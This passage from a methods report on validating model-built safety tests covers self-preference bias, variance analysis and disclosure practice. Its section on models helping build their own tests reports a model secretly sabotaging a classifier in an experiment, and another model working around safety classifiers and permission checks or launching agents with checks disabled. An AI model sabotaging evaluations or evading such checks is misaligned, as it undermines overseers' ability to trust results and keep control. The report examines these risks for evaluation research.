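Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Their combined effect was larger than the effect of writing alone, but the effects do not simply add up. When GPT-4.1 only judged translations of texts that people had written, its advantage was 0.44 places, more than when it also wrote the texts.

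Part of the advantage came from repetitive writing. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's repeated the same phrases, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, the texts also became easier for them to translate, which suggests that they avoided material they could not handle.

The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. It was close to zero when they wrote and judged general chat prompts in English and Korean, but larger in Bemba and Aymara. The three models' rankings of weaker open models mostly agreed. Using one model in two roles is therefore riskiest when the test is in a less common language and the target models are about equally good.

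These measurements treat the other two models' rankings as correct, but those models have biases of their own. The study also did not test refusal. In a safety test, a model might write harmful requests that it easily recognises and then grade its own borderline replies too leniently. Both would lower its measured failure rate, but the 0.55 places can't be converted into percentage points.

### Splitting the uncertainty by source

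Evaluators who use several generators or judges can use generalizability theory to calculate how much each part contributes to the uncertainty. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out this theory for tests of people in a 1972 book. It treats a score as one of many that the evaluator could have obtained with other questions, examiners or occasions, and splits the variance of the scores among these sources. The evaluator estimates the size of each source from a pilot study, then calculates how precise other designs would be.

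Suppose failure rates differ between generators with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and results on single items differ with a standard deviation of 40. (That is the spread of a yes-or-no result when the failure rate is 20%.) With G generators and N items in total, the typical error is

√(4²/G + 40²/N).

| Generators | Items in total | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
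| 1 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2.4 |

Writing ten times as many items with one generator hardly reduces the error. Dividing the original 1,000 items among four generators reduces it by more than 40%, with little extra work.

The formula assumes that the generators are a random sample of those the evaluator could have used, that their errors are independent, and that the items from each generator are independent. It also treats the 4 points as known, but an estimate of 4 points from only four generators is compatible with a true value from about 2 to 15 points.

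Shared blind spots violate the second assumption, and the pilot study will not reveal them. Suppose each generator's result is typically 4 points from the truth, but these errors have a correlation of 0.5 because all the generators avoid the same topics. The generators' results would then have a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. With four generators, the evaluator would calculate a typical error of 1.9 points instead of the correct 3.4.

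Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three judges scored 141 replies from four target models, following several versions of the instructions. The variance of the average score came from these sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
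| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Items within a category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The judges account for 73% of the variance, and for 68% to 83% if any one of them is left out. Messing estimates that using three judges and three sets of instructions, instead of one of each, would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 5%.

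These shares come from three judges and a small set of items, so the Swahili evaluator can't use them to decide where to spend money. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, differences between items were the largest source. An evaluator therefore needs a pilot study with the parts the test will use.

Ordinary confidence intervals leave out most of this variance. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, Messing calculated 95% intervals from one judge with one set of instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of these intervals contained the average result across three judges and five sets of instructions. Smaller samples produced wider intervals, so more of them contained the average. The average itself could also be wrong, because the analysis would not reveal an error that all three judges share.

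Which errors matter also depends on whether the evaluator wants to rank models or compare one with a fixed limit. A judge that adds 3 percentage points to every model's failure rate leaves the ranking unchanged but can push a model over the 12% limit. For this reason, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses separate reliability coefficients for relative and absolute scores. Messing's analysis doesn't measure whether a judge is stricter with some target models than with others, which an evaluator would need to know before ranking them.

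### Swapping one part at a time

An evaluator without enough generators and judges for a full variance analysis can still replace one part at a time and see how far the result moves. The Swahili test might give these results:

| Part replaced | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Generator | 10.9% |
| Translation system | 13.4% |
| Rubric | 15.1% |
| Judge | 9.8% |

The evaluator would report a range of 9.8% to 15.1% along with the original figure. The rubric and the judge make the most difference, so people should check those first. The translation system's 0.9-point difference could easily be chance, because results from new replies to 1,000 prompts vary by about one point.

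This range depends on which replacements the evaluator tried, so it is not a confidence interval. Two judges that make the same errors will make it misleadingly narrow. Changing one part at a time can also miss combined effects, such as when a new judge misreads only the new rubric. Testing every combination of two generators, two translation systems, two rubrics and two judges gives 16 results. The target model only has to answer four sets of prompts, though, because the evaluator can score the same replies with each rubric and judge.

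Reporting the whole range also prevents evaluators from choosing the version they like best. If four judges' results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of the four will on average be about 3 points below their mean. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label text. For 31% of the hypotheses tested, some choices of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion. By choosing those settings deliberately, a researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

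It also helps to count how many labels would have to change to reverse the conclusion. The Swahili model fails because 125 of its 1,000 replies were flagged and the limit is 120. If five of those flags are wrong, the model passes. The judge in the original example wrongly flagged 45 replies, so the evaluator can't base a decision on this result without reading the flagged replies. The evaluator also needs to read a sample of the unflagged replies, because missed failures would raise the count again.

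Sometimes the conclusion holds even though the figure is wrong. In the chained example, the test reports a failure rate of 7.0%, or 6.4% after correcting for the judge. For the true rate to exceed the 12% limit, the defective prompts and the rubric together would have to make the test miss 47% of the failures, and they make it miss 36%. The evaluator could therefore claim that the model is under the limit, but not that it fails 7% of the time.

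### Models that help to build their own tests

Some developers now use the target model to work on its own evaluation. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses staff used the model extensively to debug its evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The card acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model.

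Two experiments in the card bear on the concern. The first tested whether judges favour their own family of models. Claude models scored records of an agent's actions from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour. A model outside the test had produced all the records, but Anthropic told the judges in some cases that Claude had produced them and in others that another company's model had. Opus 4.6 favoured the records labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points. The smaller Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed a clearer preference. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, also gives a figure below 0.2 for that model.

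The effect is small but could matter near the pass mark. An average shift of 0.2 points could mean that one record in five scores a full point better. If 10% of the records were just below the pass mark, the failure rate would then fall by 2 percentage points. The experiment can't show whether a judge recognises its own family's work without a label, or whether it shares that family's blind spots.

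The second experiment tested for deliberate sabotage. Anthropic asked models to write a classifier for a purpose they were expected to dislike, and checked whether they secretly made it less effective. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 never did. An evaluator needs about 370 runs without sabotage to rule out a rate of 0.8% with 95% confidence. Anthropic describes the scenario as somewhat contrived, so the models may have suspected a test and behaved differently.

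Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues separately that the model could not have undermined its alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak and asked for a deeper investigation of whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

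The evidence is partly circular because Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 used an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, to judge the results. METR's review and tests by other outside groups reduce this problem. There is little evidence that Opus 4.6 biased its own tests on purpose, but the case that it didn't relies heavily on the model being as harmless and as limited as the tests suggested.

That case may also be weaker for newer models. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The card reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, is among the best Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks,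 or started other agents with those checks disabled. It did this to finish the user's task, not for a goal of its own, but a model that works around checks to repair a test could damage the test unintentionally.

Ordinary mistakes are a more likely problem than sabotage. Suppose one bug in the Swahili test records 30 safe replies as failures and another records 30 failures as safe, so the two cancel out. If the developer asks the model to find out why the score is so bad, it will probably find the first bug and may never look for the second. Fixing only the first lowers the reported failure rate by 3 points, even though each change to the code is correct.

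To catch this, the evaluator can keep a set of replies that people have labelled safe and unsafe, and rerun it after every repair. If the target model helped with the repair, a person or another developer's model should review the change, and should look as hard for errors that make the target model look better as for errors that make it look worse.

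## Reporting the validation and deciding whether the claim stands

The 12.5% figure alone is not enough for a reviewer to judge the Swahili result. Even if the author checked every part of the test, the reviewer can rely on those checks only if the author reports who did them, how many items they covered and what the results were.

### What to disclose about each part

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a short guide to this task. It recommends disclosing the judge's prompt and model version, how far people audited its verdicts, confidence intervals, and any ties between the evaluator and the developer. The author can give similar details for every model-made part:

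- the model's exact version, settings and full instructions
- who checked its work, what qualified them, and whether they could see another model's verdict
- how many items they checked and how they chose them
- how many errors they found, by language and type of harm
- what they removed or repaired, why, and whether they did so before seeing the target model's score.

Counts are more useful than percentages. If the judge missed 5 of 24 unsafe replies, a reviewer can work out that its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 40%, which they couldn't do from "the judge catches 79%" alone. A simple agreement rate is even less useful because it includes agreement that would occur by chance. For every judge in *Reliability without Validity*, it was 34 to 41 points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

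Some prompts are too dangerous to publish, and others would lose their value if they ended up in training data. For datasets containing such prompts, the Canadian guide suggests describing how the evaluator built and validated the dataset, and sharing the details only with trusted parties. The counts in a validation record rarely help an attacker, so secrecy is seldom a reason to leave them out.

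### A completed record

Here is a record for the Swahili test, with invented models and numbers. The target model gave one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts.

| Part | Made by | Human check | Faults found | Action before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | People (400); model G 2.1 (700 drafts) | Two policy specialists read all 700 drafts | 60 near-duplicates, 40 harmless requests | Removed all 100 |
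| Translations | System T 4.0 | A Swahili speaker who knows the policy read 300 at random | 9 had lost the harmful meaning: 7 of 60 about drugs, 2 of 240 others | Read the other 140 drug prompts too; corrected 25 in all |
| Rubric | Model R 1.3 | A specialist compared it with the policy and tried it on 60 known replies | No criterion for instructions after a warning | Added the criterion |
| Judge | Model J 3.0 | Two Swahili speakers labelled 200 random replies by the policy, without seeing the verdicts | Missed 5 of 24 unsafe replies; flagged 9 of 176 safe ones | None; the author corrected the score afterwards |

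The labels also show how the judge did on each type of harm.

| Type of harm | Replies labelled | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 80 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 72 |
| Illegal drugs | 40 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 30 |
| Everything else | 80 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 74 |

The judge agreed with people on 93% of the replies, but kappa is only 0.69. The judge may do worse on replies about drugs, although with so few unsafe replies the difference could be chance. Nobody read 560 of the translations. At the rate found in the sample, about five of those are faulty, though there could plausibly be 17.

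With the PPI++ correction, the failure rate is 11.1%, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 14.4%. The original claim was that the model fails about 12.5% of the time and so exceeds the 12% limit. The record doesn't support that claim, but it doesn't show that the model is under the limit either, because the interval includes 12%. The record also contains no prompts written by Swahili speakers, so the author can only make a claim about translated requests like these.

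### How much checking a claim needs

| Claim | Human checking it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can give forbidden help in Swahili | One flagged reply that a qualified reader confirms |
| Model B fails more often than model A on requests like these | Labels for both models' replies to the same prompts; about 330 pairs if the rates are 15% and 10% |
| The model fails on less than 12% of requests like these | About 80 random replies if people find 5% unsafe; about 800 if they find 10% |
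| The model is safe to release in Swahili | All the checks for the previous claim, plus locally written prompts and evidence about severity and real use |

These numbers assume independent prompts and accurate human labels. As the third row shows, more labels are needed when the result is closer to the limit, so the author should do a small pilot before deciding how many replies to label.

A ranking of two models can be correct even when both measured failure rates are wrong. Suppose models A and B truly fail on 10% and 14% of the prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on both. Their measured rates are 12.5% and 15.5%. Both are too high, but the order is right because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (here 0.75).

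The order holds only if the judge makes similar errors on both models. If its specificity on A's replies falls below about 91.7%, A will look less safe than B. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government institutes in ten jurisdictions, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same rubric and grader for every model so that differences in grading don't distort the comparison. The author still needs human labels for both models' replies to check that the shared grader makes similar errors on each.

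### When the judge flags nothing

Suppose the judge flags none of another model's replies to 300 independent prompts. If the true failure rate is p and the judge is perfect, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. If the judge catches only half the failures, the chance is (1 − 0.5p)³⁰⁰ and the bound is about 2%.

| Test with no flags in 300 prompts | 95% upper bound |
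|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.0% |
| Judge catches 80% of failures | 1.2% |
| Judge catches half | 2.0% |
| Judge catches half, and a fifth of the prompts are garbled | 2.5% |
| Perfect judge, but the prompts are 60 ideas in five versions that always give the same result | 4.9% |

The bound depends heavily on the judge's sensitivity, which is uncertain. If "half" means that the judge caught 20 of 40 known unsafe replies, its true sensitivity could be as low as 35%, which would raise the bound from 2.0% to 2.8%. The judge's specificity doesn't matter here, since false alarms could only have added flags.

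A reviewer can also start from the claim and calculate what share of failures the judge must catch to support it. The judge must catch at least half to show that the failure rate is below 2%, but only one in 12 to show that it is below 12%. A report with no flags may therefore support a modest claim even if the author barely tested the judge, but "the model never fails" would need far more evidence. One confirmed failure in the 300 would raise the bound to 1.6% with a perfect judge and 3.1% with one that catches half.

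The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of items from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items in its 2026 report AI 800-3. If the 300 prompts are not a fair sample of the wider population, the bound is not reliable for that population.

### Dropping a part, rebuilding it or narrowing the claim

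When a part fails its check, the author has to choose between these options, ideally by a rule they set before seeing the target model's score. Without one, they may be tempted to keep the parts that give a convenient result.

Narrowing the claim takes the least work, and it works when the fault affects a topic or language that the decision doesn't depend on. For example, if the drug prompts are faulty, an author comparing two models on fraud requests could leave them out. That wouldn't work for deciding on a Swahili release, because users will ask about drugs whether or not the test covers them.

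If the claim needs the faulty part, people should rebuild that part. In the record, the Swahili speaker had already checked every drug prompt, so the obvious next step is for people to read the remaining 160 drug replies in place of the judge. Dropping a part makes sense when the test has a better substitute. For example, a fixed rule can check whether an agent deleted a file, so the test doesn't need a judge for that.

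Sometimes the fault is in the software that connects the parts. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people reading the raw data found invented content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. Such faults are a reason to rerun the test, because correcting for the judge's errors would still treat the broken prompts as valid.

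### Changes that void earlier validation

| Change | What the evaluator must check again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version or judge prompt | The judge's errors | The prompts and the human labels |
| New target model | The judge's errors on the new model's replies | The prompts and the rubric |
| New language | The translation, the local meaning of the policy, and the judge | The English prompts |
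| New policy or rubric | The rubric, the judge and any labels that the change affects | The replies, if the prompts still fit |
| New date | Prompts that have leaked into training data or become outdated | The rest, if nothing else has changed |

A new judge takes the least work to check of any change, because it can score the replies that people have already labelled. Even a small edit to the judge's instructions needs this check. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found no judge setup that was reliable throughout its tests, and minor changes in formatting or wording could affect the verdicts.

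A company can also withdraw a judge model while an evaluator is still using it. NFHA calls this a significant operational problem and recommends planning for a replacement. To detect unannounced changes in a hosted judge, the evaluator can rerun it on stored replies before each test and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. If the judge has changed its verdict on 5% of replies, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, provided the judge's verdicts don't normally vary between runs.

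A new target model takes more work because nobody has labelled its replies. The same model may behave differently when another company hosts it or runs it in a compressed form, so the record should also name the provider.

### Official and industry guidance

The guidance closest to the Swahili case is *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. It covers tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It advises against "sole reliance" on machine-translated English benchmarks, unvalidated judges, prompts in one language or a single overall score.

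NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. AI 800-2 was still a draft when the international network built on it in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's practices by number, and the table below uses the same numbers.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Developers can show that they meet the EU's AI Act by following the code or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter said in a statement on the same site that they expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

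| | Frontier Model Forum | NIST draft | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capability | Models that pose systemic risks |
| Choosing a test | Experts who are native speakers; prompts written for the local culture | A clear objective, then benchmarks that fit it (1.1, 1.2) | Internal and external validity (Appendix 3) |
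| Running it | Attacks by native speakers | Comparable and realistic conditions, at a reasonable cost (2.1) | The best available ways to draw out what a model can do, matched to likely misusers (Appendix 3.2) |
| Checking and reporting | A separate judge check for each language and culture; results by language, harm type and rater disagreement | Uncertainty, item-level results and qualified claims (3.1–3.3) | Reproducible results (Appendix 3) and independent outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5) |
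| Left unspecified | Sample sizes, acceptable judge error, and how much other evidence is enough | When to repeat an evaluation | How many verdicts people should check, and what error rate is acceptable |

The Forum's advice is the most specific about model-made parts, but avoiding "sole reliance" is a weak standard. A developer with 1,000 machine-translated prompts and ten local ones would meet it. A developer could also validate a judge on 20 replies per language and still know almost nothing about its sensitivity. The brief also recommends updating the tests regularly but gives no schedule.

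Practice 3.1 of NIST's draft warns that prompt format and other conditions can introduce random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis may not cover. This warning supports swapping parts. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says the draft treats evaluation as a single event and doesn't say what should trigger a new one. The comment also asks NIST to recognise safe behaviour as a separate subject from capability and security.

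The EU code's requirements are broader. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 also requires tests to fit the model's expected use. That is a good argument for testing in Swahili if people will use the model in Swahili, but it doesn't settle who should check the translation.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, the code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark results are part of the evidence for this similarity. A judge can miss more failures in one model than in the other, so a developer that claims this exemption should report the judge's errors on each model separately.

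The international network's guide fills some of the gaps. It recommends validating judges against human judgements on a representative sample, keeping the judge's logs, and refining prompts and settings on items that aren't used for the final score. But it gives no sample size or acceptable error rate, and it excludes red-teaming, refusal tests, tests that evaluators build themselves, and the interpretation of results. Several of these exclusions apply to the Swahili test.

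### The cost of checking and the cost of a wrong decision

The network also leaves open which checks an evaluator with little money should do first. In the Swahili test, the flagged replies are the best place to start. The judge flagged 125, and people have read 28 of them. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every reply, the other 97 would take them about 16 hours between them. If they confirmed 61, the estimate would become 10.5%, and its interval would shrink from about ±3.3 points to ±2.7. But the one-sided 95% upper bound would still be above the limit, at 12.8%.

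Reading the remaining 703 replies would take another 117 hours. In this example, the reviewers would find 100 unsafe replies in total, and the upper bound would drop to 11.7%. The model would narrowly pass, but the claim would still cover only translated requests. At $30 an hour, all 133 hours would cost about $4,000, which is a small price for correcting a false alarm if Swahili speakers would benefit from the model.

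The same checks can prevent false assurance. Suppose a developer is about to release a model whose true failure rate on harmful requests is 15%, and one in 1,000 messages is a harmful request. Ten million messages would lead to 1,500 harmful replies. If the checks have a one in ten chance of stopping the release, they prevent 150 of them on average, at a cost of about $27 each. Many would do no damage, but a few could do a great deal, so the average cost is a poor guide to the most serious requests.

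Besides the expense, reviewers have to read disturbing material, and the Forum warns that translators and online translation services can leak dangerous content. For tests about weapons, the developer may find very few people who know both the language and the science. If it can't find any before the deadline, it can delay the release in that language or restrict the model there until someone has done the checks.
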